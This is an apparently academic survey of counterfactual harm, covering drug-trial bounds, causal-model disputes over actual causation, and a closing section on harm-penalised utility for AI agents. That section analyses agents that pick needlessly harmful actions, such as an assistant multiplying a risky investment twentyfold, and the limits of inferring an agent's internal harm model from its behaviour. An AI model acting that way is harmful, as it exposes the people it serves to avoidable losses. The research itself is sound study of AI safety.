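Whether a person would choose to take the drug is a trait that the trial did not record. According to the trial, 21% of men would recover without the drug and 49% would recover with it. When men choose for themselves, 21% decline the drug and recover, so they must be all of the men who would recover without it. Similarly, the 49% who take the drug and recover must be all of the men who would recover with it. Men who would decline the drug therefore never recover if they get it, so the drug harms 21% of men and helps 49%. The trial results are the same for women, but the same method shows that women who would decline the drug always recover if they get it, and that those who would take it never recover without it. The drug therefore harms no women and helps 28%.

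Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". The standard rule is to treat whenever treatment raises the probability of recovery, and no other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries. If doctors instead treated only when the share of patients helped was more than three times the share harmed, men would go untreated, because the 49% helped is less than three times the 21% harmed. Only 21% of men would then recover, instead of the 49% who recover with treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud also side with the standard approach, which they call interventionist, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023).

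If doctors can find out the trait, they do not need the counterfactual figures. In this example they could ask each man whether he wants the drug and follow his answer, and 70% of men would recover. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that if another policy would produce more recoveries than treating everyone, the share of people harmed by the treatment is at least as large as the difference in recovery rates. This is because anyone who recovers only under the other policy must be someone it leaves untreated and the treatment would have harmed. Letting men choose produces a recovery rate 21 percentage points higher than treating them all, so the drug harms at least 21% of men.

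Dawid and Senn also doubt that one can combine the two sources of data in practice, because the people in a trial usually differ from those outside it. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which had two parts with almost identical designs. The patients in the two parts still differed significantly at the start, and outcomes for patients on the same drug differed between the parts.

The practical objection seems stronger than the ethical one. The ethical objection, that the counterfactual rule is wrong because it leads to fewer recoveries, assumes that a death the doctor causes is no worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. Anyone who gives extra weight to harm rejects that assumption. Where two treatments have the same survival rate, as in the example of Richens and colleagues, choosing the less harmful one leads to no more deaths.

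The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* shows how closely the two sides are related. Mueller and Pearl's probability of harm is Richens and colleagues' expected harm with no treatment as the default. Mueller and Pearl do not state an explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues follow Dawid and Senn in attributing to them a rule of this form:

treat if and only if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) · P(harm).

Here λ ≥ 0 is the extra weight given to harm. The average effect of a treatment is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, so setting λ to 0 gives the standard rule that Dawid and Senn defend.

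Beckers and colleagues criticise both sides. They think Mueller and Pearl's approach has the problems of but-for causation and of taking no treatment as the default, and that Dawid and Senn's has the problems of maximising expected utility, which seems to require killing a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five patients.

They add that the dispute concerns harm to one individual, while health policy affects groups. They propose penalizing policies that harm an identifiable group much more than average. With this penalty, hidden traits matter even when the expected harm stays the same. By their measure, Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 20% overall but 100% for allergic patients, a difference that can't be seen in a model that leaves out the allergy.

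### Chance that no hidden fact explains

Dawid and Senn also have a philosophical objection to the calculations, which assume that each patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she did not get. They think this assumption makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, offers a middle ground by dropping this assumption. In his models, the direct causes of a variable may fix only the probabilities of its values. To work out a counterfactual, one keeps a variable's actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs, and otherwise draws a new value at random. Suppose a patient went untreated and died. If treatment sometimes works, she might have recovered with it and she might not have, and there need be no further fact about which. (Beckers has a separate account of actual causation for such models,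 but the calculations here use but-for comparisons.)

In a model with only treatment and recovery, and no hidden traits, let p be the probability of recovery with treatment and q the probability without it. Beckers shows that the probability of benefit is p(1 − q). By the same reasoning, the probability of harm is q(1 − p). For Treatment 2 this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a trial now gives an exact figure instead of a range. But Treatment 1 has the same survival rates, so its probability of harm in this model is also 0.1.

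Adding an intermediate variable corrects the figure for Treatment 1. Let this variable represent whether the treatment cures the disease, and let survival depend directly on it alone. Suppose a patient on Treatment 1 was not cured and died. Without treatment, she would not have been cured either, so the variable would have had the same value and she would still have died. Treatment 1 therefore harms nobody.

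In a deterministic model, adding an intermediate step cannot change Richens and colleagues' basic measure if the existing relations stay the same. Here, adding the step changes the harm from 10% to 0%, although the survival rates are the same. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explain that nondeterministic models are meant to include every direct cause of each variable, a standard few medical models could meet.

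Watson and Beckers note that even a treatment that leaves the probability of recovery at q has a probability of harm of q(1 − q). A sugar pill would therefore harm 25% of patients with a disease from which half recover. If we delete the arrow from the pill to recovery, every probability of recovery stays the same, but the probability of harm becomes zero, because recovery then keeps its actual value whether or not the patient takes the pill.

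A nondeterministic model can also include hidden traits. If patients with trait z recover with probability p_z when treated and q_z when not, the probability of harm is the average of q_z(1 − p_z). This equals

q(1 − p) − Cov(p_z, q_z),

where p and q are the overall rates and Cov is the covariance. The harm is less than q(1 − p) if patients who do well without treatment also tend to do well with it, and more if they tend to do badly with it. For Treatment 2, the covariance is 0.1, 0 or −0.1 in the three refinements above, which again gives harms of 0%, 10% and 20%.

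Watson and Beckers prove that if any hidden traits are possible, models with irreducible chance allow exactly the same joint probabilities as deterministic ones, so irreducible chance does not narrow the range by itself. The figure of 10% for Treatment 2 follows only if no hidden trait matters. If some chance is irreducible, a patient's harm of 1/2 may stay at 1/2 however much we learn about her.

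### Narrowing the range with assumptions

One can also narrow the range by ruling out some of the possible hidden facts. The strongest such assumption is that no patient would recover only if untreated, which makes the harm zero by definition. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, under which treatment does not lower a patient's probability of recovery, whatever her hidden traits. Harm is still possible, because a treated patient may by chance fail to recover when she would have recovered without treatment.

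They apply it to the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, combined with new observational data. They set λ to 2, so the benefit must be more than three times the harm. Since the benefit is 28 percentage points more than the harm, the harm must be below 14%.

| What we know or assume | Share harmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| trial only | 0–21% | undecided |
| trial and observational data | 0–16% | undecided |
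| the same, with stochastic monotonicity | 0–11.5% | treat |
| the same, if nobody recovers only without treatment | 0% | treat |

Watson and Beckers point out that a decision may not require an exact figure. Dawid and Senn had used another data set to show that the harm can remain unknown, somewhere between 0% and 12%. But every value in that range is below 14%, so treatment is already the right choice under the rule.

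Data can refute stochastic monotonicity but cannot confirm it. A treatment might raise the probability of recovery in every group that researchers have measured and still be deadly for people with an allergy that nobody has identified.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses similar assumptions to limit the harm from a decision aid. A classifier narrows the possible labels for an image to a few, and a human expert must choose one of these. The aid does harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the aid.

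The stronger assumption is that removing wrong options never makes a correct expert wrong, as long as the correct label is still among the options. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would be right without the aid and the aid has removed the correct label. Researchers can count these cases using only the experts' unaided answers, without deploying the aid. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares what the same expert would do on the same occasion with two different sets of options.

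The weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that removing wrong options never lowers the experts' success *rate* on an image. Under this assumption, the previous count is only a lower bound on the harm. Adding the cases in which the expert alone is wrong and the aid keeps the correct label gives an upper bound. This is because the aid does harm only when the expert using it fails, and when the correct label remains, experts with the aid fail no more often than experts alone.

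Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds is often large. In one of their tests, simulated experts were right 77.1% of the time by themselves. In the extreme case, an aid that removes no labels changes nothing and so does no harm, but the upper bound on harm is still 22.9%, the experts' whole error rate.

The researchers tested the method on people's guesses about noisy photographs, including 194,407 guesses by 2,751 people who were using the aid. Under the stronger assumption, the aid did some harm whenever it restricted people's choices, and there was a trade-off between accuracy and harm. When the researchers limited harm to 1% of cases, the most accurate settings exceeded that limit.

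## Which model's verdict should count

Batman's heart attack harmed him only in the larger model of his death, which has separate variables for whether the heart attack killed him (S) and whether the cannonball did (K). There are at least seven ways to respond to such conflicts between models. Most of them are theories of causation, but they bear on harm too because, according to Beckers and colleagues, most of their analysis of harm would also work with other definitions of actual causation.

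### Defending a choice of variables

Halpern and Hitchcock think several models of a situation can be legitimate. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can in principle check them. But "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each could be right within a suitable model. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes still has to justify using a model that includes them, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair objection.

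Halpern and Hitchcock's test is whether a choice of variables leads to wrong, misleading or incomplete predictions about interventions. They draw several rules from it:

- If two events are rival causes, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. To show that one gunman fired the fatal shot, a prosecutor might point to the side on which the bullet entered.
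- Different variables should not describe logically related events. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so no intervention could set these two separately.
- The values of a single variable should exclude one another. A variable for whether Suzy's rock or Billy's hits the bottle breaks this rule, because both rocks might hit it, or neither.
- Events at different times may need separate variables. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With one variable for whether there is a fire, he goes only if there is no fire, and there is a fire only if he goes. These equations have no solution.

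The larger model of Batman's death is better under the rule about rival causes, because the smaller one has no variable whose value depends on what killed him.

The rules can be hard to apply. Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives on time. If the model has variables for whether the train takes each track, the modified definition makes throwing the switch a cause of the arrival. If we hold fixed that the train did not take the right track and then undo the switch, the train takes neither track and does not arrive. Halpern and Hitchcock object that a train cannot be on both tracks at once, so the variables are not independent. They prefer variables for whether something blocks each track. Neither track was blocked, and if we hold that fixed, the train arrives however the switch is set, so throwing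 the switch is not a cause. This verdict is better, but their objection does not quite explain what was wrong with the first one, which depended on the train taking neither track rather than both.

A modeller who ranks worlds by normality has even more choices to defend. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that one could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that supports it. They answer that the norms people use are not arbitrary. In one experiment, a department's policy allowed administrative assistants to take pens but forbade professors to, and participants were more likely to name the professor's action than the assistant's as a cause of the resulting problem. The law also supplies norms. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for example, it matters whether the belt met the legal standard for strength.

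The main weakness of this approach is that two models can both withstand criticism and still give different verdicts. Beckers and colleagues accept this. They do not expect causal models alone to settle whether harm occurred, but argue that people must make the causal structure explicit before they can debate the question. That is a good reason to use causal models, but a court still has to decide the case when the models' verdicts conflict.

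### Causation relative to what was possible

One could instead accept that both verdicts are true, each relative to a different model. Using variables does not by itself commit anyone to this relativism. McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that most theories count one event as a cause of another if *some* suitable model gives that verdict. Causation is then not relative to a particular model, provided that we can say which models are suitable. A suitable model must at least be accurate.

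McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that a model's accuracy is relative to a range of possibilities, which McDonald calls a "modal profile". Suppose Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. A model that records only whether the chip is red implies that if the chip were red, Alice would peck. This is true if we hold fixed how the factory works, because any red chip there is scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any colour.

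Another of McDonald's examples is closer to harm. The Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose that the greenhouse is unlocked only during the twenty minutes when biscuits are available, and that the biscuits are at the far side of the palace. He could then eat biscuits or water the plant, but not both, so one variable with two values is enough, and eating the biscuits caused the plant's death. If the timetable could have been different, he might have done both, and the biscuits were irrelevant. If losing the plant made the Queen worse off, whether he harmed her by eating the biscuits also depends on whether the model treats the timetable as fixed.

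McDonald concludes that causation itself holds relative to a modal profile. Once we fix the possibilities, what caused what does not depend on us. McDonald acknowledges the drawback that there is then no fact about what caused what independent of the possibilities considered, but thinks this is no great loss. McDonald can also explain why the verdict about the biscuits sounds wrong. People generally prefer causal claims that hold under ordinary conditions, because they can use such claims without keeping track of peculiar facts about locks and timetables.

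We can treat Batman's death in the same way. If we hold fixed that a flaming cannonball kills any living person it hits, he dies in every possibility without the heart attack. If we allow that the cannonball might have failed to kill him, he lives in at least one. This explains why the two models disagree, but not having a single answer matters more for harm than for causation in general. The injured driver Bob and the car's manufacturer could each be right relative to their own list of options, but Bob's compensation would depend on which list the court used. To choose a list, we would again have to defend a model by argument.

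### Letting the most detailed true model decide

On the usual view, causation in *some* suitable model is enough. This favors more detailed models, because under the modified definition a conservative extension never removes a harm done by a single event. Suppose one suitable model conservatively extends all the others. Then an event does harm in some suitable model exactly when it does harm in that most detailed one. Hall, whom McDonald cites as an exception, requires *every* suitable model to agree. If all the suitable models extend one small model, an event that does no harm in the small model then does no harm on Hall's view, even if it does harm in the larger ones. Batman's heart attack harmed him on the usual view, but not on Hall's if the small model is suitable.

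Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a related test. If adding variables eventually stops changing a verdict, we have strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. With the modified definition, the verdict on a single event always settles, because it can change only once, from no harm to harm. We can therefore know that a verdict of harm has settled, but a verdict of no harm may stay the same through a hundred new variables and change at the next one.

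The greatest difficulty for this view is that it implies too many harms. A very detailed model would have separate variables for the pain of an injection and the protection it gives, for each child's survival in Sophie's choice, and for the first sharpshooter's shot. Including these variables led to verdicts of harm that are hard to accept. The rule against logically related variables excludes the spurious harm from the passer-by's whistling, but an injection's pain and its protection are separate effects, and no rule excludes having a variable for each.

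A defender could plausibly reply that the injection does a real but small harm that its benefits outweigh. That reply does not work for Sophie's choice or the officer's inaction, which are strict harms. There may also be no most detailed model, because a modeller can always add another variable.

### Ignoring inessential variables

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) proposes that a theory of causation should be "model-invariant", meaning that removing an inessential variable from a model never changes the theory's verdict. Inessential variables lie along the path from the cause to the effect, or feed into that path. Gallow argues that existing theories wrongly let these variables affect their verdicts. The paper gives an early version of the theory Gallow published in 2021 as *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*.

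One of Gallow's examples shows how the modified definition fails this test. A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and survives. He would also have survived if the boulder had stayed where it was. In a model with variables for the boulder's fall, the jump and his survival, the fall is not a cause of his survival. We can then add a variable for whether the boulder reaches the spot where he was standing, which it does exactly when it falls. If we hold fixed that it reaches the spot and remove the fall, he has no warning, does not jump, and dies, so the fall is now a cause of his survival. The new variable has only one cause and one effect and creates no additional path, so the example also counts against Halpern and Hitchcock's suggestion that new variables matter only if they change the arrangement of paths.

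Gallow labels each value of each variable as default (normal) or deviant. One event *produces* another if an unbroken chain of deviant values links them. Batman's heart attack, the fact that it killed him, and his death are all deviant, so the heart attack produced his death. The cannonball's chain breaks because the cannonball did not kill him. The hiker's chain ends in survival, which is a default. Gallow follows Hall in showing that a case of preemption and a case like the hiker's can have equations of the same form, so a theory needs extra information to distinguish them. Because production still depends on which inessential variables a model includes, Gallow weakens it until the verdicts no longer change. On the resulting account, producing an effect is sufficient for causing it but not necessary.

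In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe this as perhaps the strongest competitor to their own theory. One drawback of using it in an account of harm is that it relies on labels for default values. Gallow grants that a theory using these labels is incomplete without an independent explanation of which values are defaults. That is easy to give for the networks of idealised neurons that Gallow studies, where not firing is the default, but harder for tips and golf clubs. Disputes over what is normal would then affect both the causal verdict and the default utility. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald argues that people who think causation does not depend on us have reason to resist such a normative ingredient, and proposes a new condition on suitable models instead.

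The other drawback is that invariance cannot extend to every true model. If we drop both S and K from the larger model of Batman's death, we get D = H ∨ C, in which the heart attack (H) and the cannonball (C) have identical roles and are both deviant. Any theory that uses only this model must treat them alike. Gallow must count at least one of the dropped variables as essential to say that the heart attack was a cause and the cannonball was not. Model-invariance explains why the added boulder variable should not matter, but we still need a reason to include variables that distinguish the two ways of dying.

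### Finding the right level of description

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportionate to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his version of the pigeon example, the bird pecks at anything red, so "the chip is scarlet" is too specific a cause. For Alice, who pecks only at scarlet, "the chip is red" is too general. James Woodward adds the requirement of stability, which means that a causal relation must still hold when background conditions change.

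Several earlier verdicts went wrong because the cause was not proportionate. Total cholesterol is too general a cause of heart disease, and "rescue" is too general a cause of Betty's broken arm. For the care-home resident who reacts badly to any amount of the drug, "treated" is proportionate and "50 mg twice" is too specific, but both descriptions gave a harm of 0.8. It would be odd for a patient to lose her claim because she stated the dose too precisely. When a coarse model meets the three conditions for carrying over but-for harm, proportionality can show which description is more informative, but it does not change whether there was harm or how much.

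What counts as proportionate also depends on what was possible. In the factory yard, every red chip is scarlet, so "red" and "scarlet" fit Alice's pecking equally well. McDonald (2022) argues in *Actual Causation* that relativism can defend a strong version of proportionality against several objections. That may well be right, but the level of description would then depend on which possibilities we choose, so it could not settle that choice.

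Proportionality does not help much with preemption. If the effect is Batman's death, the heart attack made no difference to it. If the effect is his death at that exact moment, the heart attack did make a difference, but it shortened his life by only a millisecond. Neither answer matches the harm people have in mind. Stability comes closer, because heart attacks kill people under a wide range of conditions and very few victims are about to be hit by a cannonball. But Batman was, so his heart attack is an exception to an otherwise reliable generalisation.

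### What causal claims are for

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the purpose of causal claims rather than from intuitions about examples. Researchers who have tried every intervention in every context might adopt the simplest model that fits the results. But more outcomes may be possible than they have seen, so they should also take seriously models with fewer causal arrows and more chance. Beckers defines causation so that learning that one event caused another rules out every such model with no path from the first to the second.

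The definition uses *structural simplifications*, which are models made by deleting arrows from the original. After an arrow into a variable is deleted, that variable can take any value that its old equation could have given for some value of the missing input. An arrow can be deleted only if this leaves no other path between the two variables, and if the remaining inputs, at their actual values, still guarantee what actually happened. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if, in the original model or some simplification, Y might have been different had X been different.

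In the Suzy and Billy example, Beckers deletes the arrow from Billy's rock hitting to the bottle shattering. The bottle then still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but may or may not shatter if it doesn't. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because every permitted deletion either leaves the shattering independent of his throw or cuts his throw off from the bottle entirely.

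Beckers does not apply the definition to harm, but we can use it in place of the modified definition. In the larger model of Batman's death, the heart attack harmed him, by the same reasoning as for Suzy. In the small model, we can delete the arrow from the cannonball to the death. A heart attack still guarantees death, but without one Batman might have lived, so the heart attack harmed him in this model too. By the same reasoning, the cannonball harmed him in the small model. It did not harm him in the larger one, so the verdict on the cannonball now depends on the model.

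The definition also rules out two of the strangest harms. In the injection example, one cannot delete the arrow from the protection to the outcome, because the pain alone would not guarantee that the patient survives, and the other arrows are needed for similar reasons. The only remaining alternative is no injection and death, so the injection did no harm. The arrows in Sophie's choice are just as necessary, and choosing the other child would have been equally bad, so the choice did not harm her either. But the officer's inaction still counts as harming the soldier, since the first sharpshooter's shot made no difference to his death once the second had fired. The whistling also still counts as flooding the cellar if the model has a variable for silence.

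Beckers's new definition is more stable than his earlier one. Suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Under the earlier definition, but not the new one, adding a variable for whether Suzy's aim would have been accurate makes her failure to throw a cause of the bottle's breaking. The new definition still fails Gallow's test, because adding the variable for where the boulder lands makes the boulder's fall a cause of the hiker's survival.

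One could object that claims about harm have other purposes, such as deciding who owes compensation, and that a definition designed for discovering causal structure may not serve them. Beckers can reply that his definition agrees with his earlier one on all the standard examples he discussed, so designing it for discovery does not seem to have distorted its verdicts. But someone who starts from a concept's purpose when defining it should eventually define harm that way too.

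#### Does it help to do without causal models?

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation for any framework that has counterfactuals, including the possible worlds that philosophers often use. Roughly, A caused B if both are true and, for some other true statement C, B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. As in the modified definition, the cause must also be minimal.

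The modeller has to specify which statements can serve as C. If C can only join statements of the form "this variable has this value" with "and", the definition gives the same verdicts in causal models as the modified one. If C can also contain "or", Billy's throw becomes a cause. It is true that either Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not, and on Halpern and Pass's way of evaluating such statements, we can keep this true by supposing that neither rock hit. If C can be any statement at all, the definition becomes trivial. Whenever A and B both occurred, it is true that either A occurred or B did not, and if we keep that true while supposing that A did not occur, then B did not occur either.

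Under this definition, whether something counts as a cause therefore depends on the choice of language rather than the choice of variables. Batman's heart attack is a cause if the language permits the statement "the cannonball did not kill him", which has the same role as K in the larger model.

The new framework does help with unrealistic alternatives. Suppose someone runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code, and the bomb explodes. According to the modified definition, his running away was a cause, because entering the right code would have prevented the explosion. According to the new definition, if C cannot include "or", his running away was a cause only if he would have entered the right code had he stayed. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but prefer the modified definition's answer for a one-digit code. If the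 explosion destroyed a house, the choice of definition would also affect whether he counts as having harmed its owner. Beckers and colleagues count entering the right code as an available contrast even if he had no realistic chance of finding it.

### Giving up the notion of harm

Bradley proposes replacing harm with better-behaved notions. This would avoid the conflict, since nobody would then ask whether the heart attack harmed Batman. In the passage Beckers and colleagues quote, he argues for this on the grounds that the counterexamples to the counterfactual account seem fatal and no alternative has won much support.

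Causal models of harm give this proposal some support. In both models of Batman's death, he dies, death is worse for him than life, and he would have died without the heart attack. More generally, a conservative extension never changes how well off someone ended up or how well off they would have been under each alternative. Disagreement arises only when we combine these facts with actual causation to decide whether someone was harmed.

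But the better-behaved notions also omit something people need. If a second robber would have taken Bob's wallet a minute later, the first robber made no lasting difference to how well off Bob was, yet nobody would conclude that he owes Bob nothing. To explain why he owes Bob something, we have to say that he caused the loss, and that verdict may again depend on the model. Bradley could reply that we should discuss causation and responsibility directly, without also asking about harm. That may suit philosophers, but lawmakers still use the word. The European Union's proposed AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times, and stakeholders told the European Commission that it was important to define the term. Beckers and colleagues also believe that causal models resolve the examples that led Bradley to give up on the concept.

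The table applies each of the seven answers to Batman's heart attack, with being alive as the default.

| Answer | Did the heart attack harm him? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the choice of variables | yes | the model should distinguish the rival causes of death |
| Make causation relative to possibilities | depends | it did if he could have survived the cannonball |
| Use the most detailed true model | yes | that model includes K |
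| Ignore inessential variables | yes | a chain of deviant events links it to his death |
| Find the proportionate level | no, or hardly | he would have died a millisecond later |
| Start from the purpose of causal claims | yes | he might have lived if we leave the cannonball's effect open |
| Give up harm | no verdict | the other facts about his death are enough |

The injection example distinguishes some of these answers better than the Batman example does. The injection harmed the patient if the most detailed true model decides and we keep the modified definition, but not under Beckers's 2025 definition. This is one reason to restrict which facts we can ignore or hold fixed, as well as which variables we include.

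## Harm judged inside a model that an AI system learns

Lawyers can argue about which model of a case to use, but a system that weighs harm whenever it chooses an action has to use the model it has, which it may have learned from data. Changing that model can therefore change what the system does, as well as what people conclude afterwards.

### Subtracting harm from utility

Richens and colleagues propose that such a system should maximise the expected value of a harm-penalised utility,

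V = U − λh.

Here U is the user's utility, h is the harm relative to a default action, and λ is again the extra weight given to harm. The agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return either enlarges the investment or cancels it, whatever the multiple. It never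 makes the clever trade, because it penalises every action that leaves Alice exposed to the market's ordinary fluctuations. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if the weight on the penalty, λ, is above about 11.9, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

### Objectives that look only at outcomes

One might hope to avoid causal models by choosing a better reward function. Richens and colleagues argue that this can't work in general. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Expected utility is factual, and so is a reward function learned from human feedback. They then ask whether an agent would ever take a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (Their own term is "strictly harmful", but this is a different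 notion from strict harm in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern.)

Maximising the harm-penalised utility V never leads to such an action, since switching to the alternative would increase V. But they argue that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions will make maximising it lead to such an action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that the user's utility depends enough on the outcome that, for the default action and two others, the best result of each is better than the worst result of the others.

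In outline, the proof gives all three actions the same expected utility and then constructs two models with identical outcome probabilities. One non-default action is more harmful than the other in the first model and less harmful in the second. The models differ only in whether that action turns out badly in the cases where the default would have turned out well. A factual objective has the same value in both models, so it ranks the two actions the same way in both. It therefore allows the more harmful choice in at least one model.

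This is less alarming than the paper's claim that standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies". The proof depends on limiting the agent to two options at a time. An agent rewarded only for taking the default action never does any harm, because the default's harm is always zero, although such an agent would be useless. An agent that maximises expected utility can choose a needlessly harmful action only if another action has the same expected utility.

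No data about outcomes could distinguish the proof's two models, so an agent that learned its causal model from such data might have learned the wrong one. Its harm penalty would then favour the wrong action. The guarantee for the proposed remedy, harm-penalised utility, covers only harm as the agent's model calculates it, which may differ from the harm that people suffer.

### An experiment with drug doses

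Richens and colleagues tried the penalty on a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials and predicts how much a daily dose improves patients' symptoms. Utility is the improvement, and the default action is a dose of zero.

The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

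With the parameters the paper lists, the expected improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Because the expected harm is so small, λ has to be large to make much difference. The paper defends large values of λ on the grounds that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm.

The harm figure also rests on an assumption that the trials could not test. Part of the variation between patients comes from a noise term, which the model holds constant for each patient at every dose, so the noise cancels when one compares a dose with no dose. If each patient's noise differed from dose to dose, the model could predict the same trial results but a higher expected harm.

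### A decision that changes with the model

Treatment 2, which raises the survival rate from 50% to 80% but kills allergic patients, shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Suppose survival has utility 1 and death 0, the default is no treatment, and λ is 2. Leaving patients untreated has a harm-penalised utility of 0.5. Treating them has a harm-penalised utility of 0.8 − 2h, where h is the share of patients who die on the treatment but would have lived without it.

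| What the model implies about the allergy | h | Value of treating | Value of not treating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only patients who would die untreated have it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | treat |
| it is unrelated to survival without treatment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | treat |
| only patients who would survive untreated have it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | do not treat |

Suppose an agent's model contains only treatment and survival, and assumes that a patient's results with and without the drug are independent. This is the case in the second row, so the agent gives the drug. Someone then refines the model by adding a variable for whether the patient is robust enough to survive untreated, and finds that only robust patients have the allergy. The agent now leaves everyone untreated. The utilities, λ and the predicted survival rates haven't changed, but half of the patients die instead of a fifth.

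The choice changes because the simple model was wrong about how often the two results go together. If it had started with the correct figure of 20%, adding the trait would not have changed the expected harm or the choice. Deciding by the upper limit on harm, here 20%, would give the same choice in all three rows, but that choice would be not to treat, even if the drug harmed nobody.

If the agent could tell which patients were robust before choosing, it would need no harm penalty in the last row, because treating only the other patients would save everyone.

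For more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues suggest taking counterfactuals from deep learning models. One existing model generates the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. A second model could then predict the years of healthy life lost. Nobody can check such a scan against what would really have happened. Counterfactuals can be checked in a simulation, by repeating a run with the same noise and a different action.

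### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Suppose an observer wants to know how much harm an AI system's decisions cause according to the system's own causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what the observer can infer from behaviour alone. They assume that the system acts as if it maximised expected utility in some internal causal model, but make no claim about how it works inside. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the probabilities of all the observed variables under each decision.

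They define harm as Richens and colleagues do, but calculate it in the internal model. Utility is either 0 or 1, so the expected harm of a decision is the probability, according to that model, that the decision turns out badly and a baseline decision would have turned out well. Let p be the success rate of the decision and q that of the baseline. The observer can then conclude only that

max(0, q − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

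This follows from bounds that Tian and Pearl derived. *Causality in the Can* (2024) sets them out in full. The preprint by Bellot and colleagues instead gives the range for the probability that both decisions turn out well, which runs from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). For the treatment above, that range would put the harm between 30% and 50%, even though only 20% of patients die on the treatment. They identify the right event in their proof, so this looks like a slip in the final formula.

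The corrected range for the treatment is 0% to 20%, the same range a trial leaves open. So we can learn no more about the harm in a grounded agent's internal model by watching the agent than about the real harm from a trial.

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses a decision over the baseline only if p is at least q, and the lower limit is then zero. Its choices can therefore never prove that its internal model assigns any expected harm to a decision the agent prefers. The upper limit can be more informative. If a decision succeeds 99% of the time, the internal model can assign it an expected harm of at most 1%. An agent's behaviour is even less informative about counterfactual fairness, which concerns how a person would have fared as a member of another group. The possible values for fairness always span a range of width 1 that includes zero.

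The hidden parts of the model start to matter when circumstances change. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and two internal models it might have make identical predictions about both. The AI then advises patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. For these patients, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80% under one model, while the rates are 80% and 40% under the other. An observer who has seen only the original patients cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

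### Moving a utility function to a new model

An agent may also replace its model while keeping its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states of an old model, or ontology, that it no longer accepts. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and giving each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. If the map is probabilistic, the new state gets the average utility of the old states it could map to, weighted by their probabilities.

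The method looks for φ and a map in the opposite direction that together let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's prediction. It adds up the mismatches for all actions and for what the agent would observe, then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

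In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then learns that the corridor has five. The best maps found in ten runs match the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. They split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the desired result. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the new middle cell would have had a utility of about a half.

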